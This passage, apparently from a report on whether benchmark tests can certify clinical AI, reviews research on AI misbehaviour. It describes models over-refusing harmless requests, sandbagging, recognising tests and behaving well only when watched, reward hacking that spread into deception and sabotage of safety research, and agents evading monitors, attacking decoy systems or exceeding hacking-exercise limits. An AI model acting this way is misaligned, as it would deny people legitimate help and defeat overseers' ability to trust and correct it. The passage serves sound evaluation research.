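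The evidence is stronger that material from the hidden tests of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro. In this benchmark, agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line, and hidden tests check the results. One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. In ordinary attempts, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on 1. An automated judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

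In an earlier study that Qin and colleagues replicated, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule. The model still followed the old rule, which it had learned from the test, and this kept it from doing the task correctly. Neither study establishes how the material entered training. Moonshot might have trained on the tests deliberately, or it might have accidentally included copies in a large collection of practice tasks.

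### Choosing versions by test score

Developers also use tests to decide which version of a model to keep. Google and Meta chose the mix of pretraining data for their Gemma and Llama 3 models partly by training models on different mixes and comparing their benchmark results, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note. The test then influences what the models learn, even if they never see a test question. A medical school would be doing the same if it tried several curricula and kept the one that produced the highest Step 1 scores.

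Whether the chosen version is really better depends on whether its advantage carries over to other tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, describes an early check of this kind. The developers made their choices using one group of tests, then measured the same skills with tests they had set aside. On average, the choices held up. The results for two versions, each trained without one kind of data, show how much this could vary between skills:

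| Data left out | Mathematics, familiar test | Mathematics, unseen test | Following instructions, familiar test | Following instructions, unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics data | 23.5 | 23.3 | 70.6 | 18.3 |
| Artificially generated practice prompts | 30.1 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 18.0 |

The version that kept the mathematics data scored higher on both mathematics tests. The version that kept the generated prompts was 17 points ahead on the familiar instruction-following test but only 0.3 points ahead on the unseen one. A developer who looked only at the familiar tests would have thought both kinds of data taught a general skill.

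Choosing the version with the highest score also favors lucky versions. Suppose a developer has 30 versions that would each get 90% of all possible questions right, and tests each one on a different random set of 500. The highest score will be about 92.7% on average, although no version is better than the others. The effect is smaller if all the versions answer the same 500 questions, because an easy or hard set then raises or lowers all their scores together.

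### Private versions on a public ranking

Some developers have made this kind of selection on a public ranking. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is:

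πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the scale Arena uses, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that developers could test unreleased versions under anonymous labels and did not have to publish every result. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 versions on the main ranking, or 43 including a separate ranking for tasks with images. Google tested 10 on the main ranking. The researchers saw no private versions from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and LMArena, which runs it, disputed several of their findings.

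To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

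The dispute is mainly about the size of the benefit. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add about 11 points to a model's score, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. The site requires at least 1,000 votes for a score. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, the same selection at that point would add about 19 points. A 19-point gain implies winning only about 53% of votes against an equally good model, but it could move a model up several places when scores are close together.

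LMArena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best model. This is reasonable when the versions differ in quality, because the best score then reflects some real improvement as well as some luck. A student benefits in the same way from trying several study methods and keeping the most effective one, but would benefit mostly from luck by sitting an exam 27 times and reporting only the best score.

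Private testing can also give a developer practice material. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, says that the site shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve their academic knowledge.

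LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained on the site itself. Although its MMLU scores stayed flat, the model may have become better at answering the open-ended questions that people ask. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and would not detect that improvement.

Arena's 2026 policy lets any developer test multiple private versions and gives no fixed limit. If a developer tested a model privately before release, the site labels the model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove any advantage gained by luck, but not the advantage a developer gains by training on the site's conversations.

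### Repeated attempts at a pass mark

Repeated attempts matter even more when a test has a pass mark, because one lucky result is enough. Suppose a model's true score is two standard errors below the pass mark. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, it has a 2.3% chance of passing once. The chance of at least one pass in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

| Attempts | Model two standard errors below the pass mark | Model one standard error below the pass mark |
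|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% |
| 30 | 50% | 99% |

With 30 attempts, a model clearly below the standard has about an even chance of passing. The USMLE's limit of four attempts would cut that chance to 9%. Four attempts still give a candidate just below the standard a good chance, but people usually study between attempts, so someone who passes the fourth time may have improved. Residency directors also hold a failure against an applicant, whereas a developer can discard a failed version without anyone outside the company knowing.

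The calculation assumes that each attempt uses new questions. If a developer submits 30 nearly identical versions to one fixed test, the versions will make many of the same mistakes, and the chance of a lucky pass will be lower than 50%. But if the developer learns which questions each version got wrong, it can correct those mistakes before the next attempt, and the chance of passing could be much higher. A regulator who sees only the successful attempt cannot tell how strong the evidence from that pass is. If the regulator retested the chosen version on new questions, a model two standard errors below the pass mark would again have only a 2.3% chance of passing.

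### When preparation helps

Training toward a test is useful when the test covers the skill well. If an exam for clinical AI used thousands of varied cases and marked the reasoning and advice that matter to patients, a developer would struggle to prepare for it without making the model better at medicine. But if it repeatedly tested the same few conditions, the easiest way to pass would be to train the model on those, and the score would overstate how well it handled other conditions.

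The same method can therefore be helpful or harmful. Mathematics practice helped the Tulu models on an unseen test, while generated prompts mostly helped them on a familiar one. A developer can tell which has happened by using a second test that it did not consult during training. Contamination and lucky selection, by contrast, can raise the score without teaching the model anything useful, even when the test covers the skill well.

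The coding studies did not measure skills outside coding, so they can't show whether developers neglected other skills while preparing for the tests.

### Rankings and tests with legal force

The studies described here all concern research benchmarks and public rankings, none of which decided whether a company could legally sell its model. Developers still thought good results were worth considerable effort. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, in which Eriksson, Purificato and other European Commission researchers review about 110 studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

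A legal requirement would give developers a stronger incentive to use these methods, but it could also carry penalties for concealing failed attempts or training on secret questions. The organizers of a voluntary ranking would find such penalties harder to impose. Evidence from rankings therefore shows which methods developers can use, but not how often they would use them under such rules.

The law may also give developers a reason to aim for low scores, which medical students taking Step 1 did not have. Eriksson and colleagues point out that, under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models have extra duties, so a developer whose model is near the threshold could benefit from a test that made it look less capable. They also cite research showing that developers can deliberately make models underperform on tests,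 which is known as sandbagging.

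## How does training toward a test change a model's behaviour?

The benchmarks in the coding and mathematics studies mostly measure what a model can do. A certification test for clinical AI would probably also measure how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests and stays within its authority. Training towards tests of behaviour can unintentionally lead a model to refuse harmless requests, behave well mainly in situations that look like tests, or satisfy the scorer without doing the task.

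### Refusing harmless requests

Suppose a safety test contains only harmful requests and gives a point for each refusal. A model that refuses everything, including a parent's question about the safe dose of a children's medicine, would get full marks. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. A harmful request usually has harmless parts. In one of the paper's examples, a model that learns to refuse a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office may also come to associate filing cabinets and office documents with refusing. The researchers rewrote harmful requests to remove the harm, for example by asking how to get the documents legally,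 and tested them on a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests at first. After training only on harmful requests, it refused all of them, as well as 96% of looser rewrites that kept little more than the general topic.

Developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, using either general examples or examples made from the harmful requests themselves. The figures are percentages:

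| Training | Mathematics problems refused | Database tasks refused | Difficult harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 17 | 86 |
| Harmful requests and about 22,000 general harmless examples | 96 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Harmful requests and 248 matched harmless examples | 1 | 5 | 59 | 8 |

With the general examples, the model refused almost every school mathematics problem. Far fewer matched examples largely fixed this, but the model then refused fewer of the harmful requests. It also still refused most of the difficult harmless ones. The model was small, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The experiment is more useful for explaining how over-refusal arises.

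Earlier measurements suggested that commercial models had a similar problem. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on 600 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones that several leading models had refused. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two sets was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. For instance, successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 57% of the harmless requests to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

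Cui and colleagues also told models to be both helpful and safe, without further training. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused roughly 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but also 55 points more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large had a better trade-off, refusing about 20 points more of the harmful requests and 10 points more of the harmless ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship between the two kinds of error across 21 models whose weights are public. The correlation was −0.03. These are some of their results on requests from OR-Bench:

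| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

This result differs from the earlier correlation partly because the two studies counted different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, so a general tendency to refuse would raise both of their measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, and a model can respond to a harmful request safely without refusing it. With only 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas could also have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. But Qwen's results are enough to show that a model can make few errors of both kinds, and Airavata's results show that a model can refuse often without being safe.

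Over-refusal matters in medicine because many legitimate questions mention drugs, injuries or suicide. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites a medical benchmark on which models complied with harmful requests and refused safe ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in 2026, refused 33.5%. Models that refused more of them were no better at avoiding dangerous actions.

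### Rewarding safe and helpful answers

OpenAI changed its training to address this problem. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A full answer to a dangerous request might be very helpful but completely unsafe, so its reward would be 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A safe answer that explains the general risks and suggests an alternative might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This reward therefore trains the model to help as much as it safely can, whereas a test that counted only refusals would give the bare refusal the highest score.

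OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model, one with the new method and one to refuse, that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to requests related to illegal activity and judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. When requests about illegal activity were openly malicious, an automated grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the new version, although the researchers thought these failures were probably less severe. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it used the method for GPT-5, but the controlled comparison is good evidence that over-refusal is avoidable.

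A certification test could count both unsafe answers and needless refusals, as China's registration tests for chatbots do. If it counted only unsafe answers, a developer could easily pass by training the model to refuse too many questions.

Students preparing for Step 1 also neglected untested subjects such as ethics, but mainly because their time was limited. By contrast, a model that refuses harmless questions could usually answer them until training on harmful ones changed its responses to similar questions. This problem may be easier for developers to correct, since 248 well-chosen examples made a large difference in the experiment by Xue and colleagues.

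### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it then acts differently. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of models working for real users, and asked questions such as whether an interaction probably came from a benchmark. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro close behind at 0.87. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always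 scored highest.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on how often it would notice a test unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The ratings also depend on which model wrote the replies being rated. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations, because some models' writing looks more test-like than others'.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. According to Li and colleagues, this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so this method gives a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

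A third method examines the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones reasonably well, scoring above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card reports that about 29% of transcripts had internal signs that a model was considering whether it was in a test. The signs were only internal in 6.5% of the model's turns and only in its words in 0.8%. Someone who read only the model's words would have missed most of the cases.

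### Behaving well only when tested

Training rewards what a model does in situations the developer creates. If all of those situations look like tests, a model that never deceives users gets the same reward as one that avoids deception only when a situation looks like a test. The developer wants the first model but could get the second, and a similar test afterwards would not reveal the difference.

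A model could take forbidden shortcuts much more often in real use than in tests. Suppose it takes them in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of test tasks, a regulator will observe shortcuts in 1% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, patients and doctors will encounter shortcuts in 9.5% of real tasks.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. They taught OpenAI models written principles against covert actions and trained the models to reason about them before acting. Covert actions became much rarer, even in situations unlike those in training, but did not disappear.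 The trained models' output also referred more often to the possibility that they might be in a test.

Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This awareness therefore probably explains part of the improvement, though the result does not give a reliable estimate of how large a part. The models could have learned both to follow the principles and to notice tests.

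Models can also start reasoning about tests without any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. According to OpenAI's account of the research, metagaming increased across safety tests, ability tests and games while the company was using reinforcement learning to improve the abilities of o3 and newer models. A sceptical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the researchers as saying that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that models rarely succeeded in cheating during this training. A model that reasons about how a task will be marked may be trying to understand an unclear request, as a student would.

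### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. The 2026 cards treat evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a serious limit on what those tests can establish. Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which were "not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

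OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo's three days of tests on a nearly finished version of the model. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum reasoning effort, the rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

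In October 2025, Anthropic decided that some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were too unreliable to publish in full. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that the model often said it was being tested during extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The scenarios were all variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise them as tests even when it did not say so. A certification test that reused a few scenarios would have the same weakness.

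A model can behave carefully during a test without being careful afterwards. The Step 1 record contains nothing comparable. Everyone who took the exam knew it was an exam, but it measured knowledge of basic medical science, and students could not answer hundreds of difficult questions just by deciding to do well that day. A high score on a behavioural test is therefore less informative than a high score on a test of knowledge.

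### Satisfying the scorer

No automatic method can recognise all good medical advice, so a developer rewards the model for high marks on a substitute measure, such as a checklist written by doctors or the judgement of another model. The model may learn to get high marks in ways the developer did not intend.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, shows a mild form of this problem. Its scorer checks each answer against a list of desirable features, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters and scored 57.2, which the adjustment reduces to 51.8. GPT-6 Astra wrote shorter answers and scored 68.2, or 64.7 after the adjustment, so length does not explain its lead. The adjustment is crude, because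 some long answers are better, but without it a developer could raise the score by training a model to pad its answers.

Reward hacking is a more serious form, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a developer might reward a model for writing a program that passes a set of checks. The model could write a program that recognises the checks and returns the expected answers, or one that stops the checks from running properly. Reinforcement learning would then make this cheating more likely.

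In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing coding checks. It became more willing to deceive people about its aims, help people with harmful plans and sabotage research on AI safety. Further training in ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in similar conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

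When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable for these tasks, it still cheated on them but misbehaved much less elsewhere. One explanation is that, without this permission, the model had learned to treat cheating as part of a generally dishonest character. Permitted cheating would not imply dishonesty, just as bluffing in poker does not make someone a liar in the rest of their life.

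The study shows that training a model to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a separate study in which models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks also behaved badly in other ways, so the finding does not depend on one company's experiment.

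*Conditional misalignment* also warns that common remedies can hide misconduct "behind contextual triggers". A model might behave well in most tests and misbehave only when its instructions resemble those it received in training. Changing the instructions may still be worthwhile, but passing a test afterwards would not prove that the misconduct had gone.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how they were scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A September system card from Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". As in its August risk report, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models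 behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Medical students also learned what earned marks, but no one has shown that practising exam questions made them more dishonest with patients or colleagues. A person brings years of relationships, habits and moral education to an exam, and a few months of practice leave most of that intact. Training a model adjusts the same weights that produce its behaviour everywhere else, so a narrow exercise can change its general conduct. A poor certification test could therefore do more harm to a model than a poor exam does to a student.

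### When good behaviour carries over

Training on good tests could also improve a model's behaviour outside those tests. If a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can become dishonest elsewhere, a model that learns to be honest in varied situations might become more honest in new ones. Some developers take this view and argue that they should respond to narrow tests by training models on broader ones.

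OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are the most detailed recent evidence for it. The company trained Astra on many examples of how its written principles apply in practice, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they occurred in other tasks. It then tested the model in situations that it had not used for training. These figures are for both models at maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use:

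| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a monitor that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy system to cheat on a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked actions and warnings after Astra's training ended, so it could not have trained the model on them. OpenAI designed the decoy test after the Hugging Face incident and did not create similar decoys for training. Astra solved only 1.3% of the hacking tasks legitimately, so it had many chances to give up and cheat. These results suggest that Astra learned something more general than how to pass particular tests.

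Outside tests provide some evidence of general improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried to mislead the models with instructions hidden in web pages, files and other material. When attackers had 15 attempts at each task, their estimated success rate fell from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against Astra. In its July 2026 card, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. That is weaker evidence than results on unfamiliar tests, since a company can use its own audit to guide development.

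The decoy result has an obvious weakness. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the setup was contrived and probably easy to recognise as a test. It notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its attempts. OpenAI says much of this reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from noticing the decoy. But a model that suspects a trick could avoid the decoy for that reason alone.

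The UK's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result when it put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went beyond the exercise, sometimes by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might have been more careful with real systems. Even so, avoiding OpenAI's decoy did not mean that Astra would respect limits in every hacking task.

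OpenAI's best evidence comes from a simulation of ordinary work. It had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, continue 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI agents, with both models starting each task from the same point. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, flagged misconduct still fell by about 57%, so awareness stated in the reasoning cannot explain the improvement.

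Some of the improvement could still come from Astra recognising that it was being tested without saying so. The two models also differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one method. The improvement was uneven too, since the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. But the simulated tasks came from real work and covered a wide range of situations, so Astra is unlikely to have only learned to recognise a few familiar tests.

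## Does passing an exam show the same thing about a model as about a doctor?

A model can behave well in a test of conduct because it recognises the test. Medical knowledge is harder to fake, but even if a model correctly answers exam questions it has never seen, a regulator still has to work out what the result implies about the model's work with patients.

### From correct answers to safe practice

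A state medical board that relies on a USMLE pass is in effect reasoning like this:

1. The candidate answered enough exam questions correctly.
2. Earlier candidates who did so tended to become safe doctors.
3. So this candidate will probably practise safely.

McGaghie, Cohen and Wayne (2011), in *Are United States Medical Licensing Exam Step 1 and 2 Scores Valid*, examine such reasoning with a framework from the testing expert Michael Kane. It divides the case for using a score into four links, and a weakness in any one of them undermines the whole case. Scoring requires evidence that examiners gave and marked the test properly. Generalisation requires evidence that the score is reliable, meaning that the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. Extrapolation requires evidence that the score is related to the ability that matters outside the exam. Decision requires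 evidence to support what people do because of the score.

Scoring and generalisation are easy to establish for a model because it can answer thousands of questions. Extrapolation from exam results to practice is much harder to establish, because the evidence for it comes from doctors who had spent years with teachers and patients before they practised, long enough for someone to notice carelessness or dishonesty.

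Candidates also share human abilities that the exam doesn't test. A doctor can usually tell when a patient has misunderstood something, and gives much the same advice when two patients describe the same problem in slightly different words. The exam can leave these abilities out because almost anyone who gets through medical school has them. A model might know as much medicine as a doctor but lack some of these abilities.

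An exam is informative only to the extent that unsafe candidates fail it more often than safe ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of the people who reach a medical licensing exam would practise safely, and that 95% of the safe candidates and 60% of the unsafe ones pass. A candidate who passes then has a 93% chance of being safe, up from 90% beforehand, so most of the board's confidence comes from outside the exam. Now suppose a regulator gives an AI system an even chance of being safe, and that 99% of safe systems and 97% of unsafe ones would pass. A pass raises the system's chance of being safe only from 50% to 50.5%.

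### Do higher-scoring doctors give better care?

Even among people, the evidence that exam scores reflect clinical skill is mixed. McGaghie and colleagues collected nine studies of 393 students, residents and more senior trainees, mostly at Northwestern University in Chicago. The studies measured clinical skills directly, including listening to the heart, leading a resuscitation, communicating with patients and inserting a catheter into a large vein. The median correlation between Step 1 scores and these skills was 0.02, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. For Step 2, the median was 0.18, and one correlation was significant.

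These studies could easily have missed a weak relationship. Five of the eight groups had fewer than 50 trainees, and medical schools and residency programmes had already selected all the trainees partly by exam results. Selection narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower correlations. A much larger study, *An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance and performance* (2003), covered 6,372 foreign graduates and 858 American students and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.38 between Step 2 and a clinical skills exam. Scores on the two exams are related, but too weakly for someone's Step 2 score to be a good guide to their clinical skills.

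Other researchers have linked scores to patients' survival. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure. All 2,525 doctors had graduated from foreign medical schools and taken Step 2 CK. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that mortality was 0.2% lower for each extra point on the exam, or about 4% for each standard deviation of 20 points.

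A later study by Norcini's group used each doctor's average score on the USMLE Steps. According to USMLE's *New Study* (2023), it covered nearly 200,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays for five common conditions, and more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists. The odds of a patient dying in hospital were 5.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's average score.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data to allow for similarities between patients of the same doctor and between doctors at the same hospital. It found that the odds of death were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in exam score (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is roughly 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients. A difference of that size matters across a whole health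 system, but a study of 50 trainees could not detect it. The mortality findings are therefore compatible with those of McGaghie and colleagues.

The mortality studies also have limits. Nobody can randomly assign exam scores to doctors, so doctors with high scores may differ in other ways that help patients. Researchers at NBME, which co-owns the exam, did the reanalysis, although their estimate is close to Norcini's. Neither the 2014 result nor the later ones are for Step 1 alone.

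Defenders of Step 1 scores sometimes argued that Step 1 correlates with other exams, which correlate with good care. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Checking the references* (2019) criticises this argument, and the arithmetic supports it in doing so. If Step 1 correlated at 0.7 with another exam, and that exam correlated at 0.2 with quality of care, the correlation between Step 1 and quality of care could be anything from −0.56 to 0.84.

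The reanalysis also shows how much patients' outcomes depend on things other than their doctor's score. About 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying was between doctors, and 12% was between hospitals. Patients of foreign graduates had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates with similar scores, a larger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation in exam score. This may be because foreign graduates face especially competitive selection to practise in the United States. Doctors with the same score can therefore differ in important ways, and a doctor and a model with the same score could differ far more.

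### Changing familiar exam questions

Models have scored well above the human pass mark on exam-style questions for years. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether these results depended on familiar patterns in the answers. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the USMLE. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them.

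All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell least, from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell most, from 81% to 43%. The two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, lost the fewest points, so the problem may have shrunk as such models became standard. "None of the other answers" is also a harder choice, because the candidate must rule out every alternative without seeing the right one. Doctors might have lost points too, but the study did not test any.

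Exam questions also supply most of the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor often has to decide what to consider before those facts are available. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a study that Rao and colleagues published in April 2026, which tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 standard cases covering successive stages of clinical work. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones. A multiple-choice exam lists the possible answers, so candidates don't have to come up with them.

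### What happened when the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised study, provides the clearest evidence of a gap between exam knowledge and its practical use. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 members of the British public to imagine themselves in these scenarios, say what they would do and name the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

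When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

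The transcripts help explain the loss:

| Relevant condition named, % of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| At some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the models did not name a relevant condition when they had to rely on what participants told them. At least 34 more were lost because participants left the condition out of their answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. The models also gave wrong suggestions alongside right ones, and participants were not good at choosing between them. Two people described a possible brain haemorrhage to a model in very similar words.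 One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

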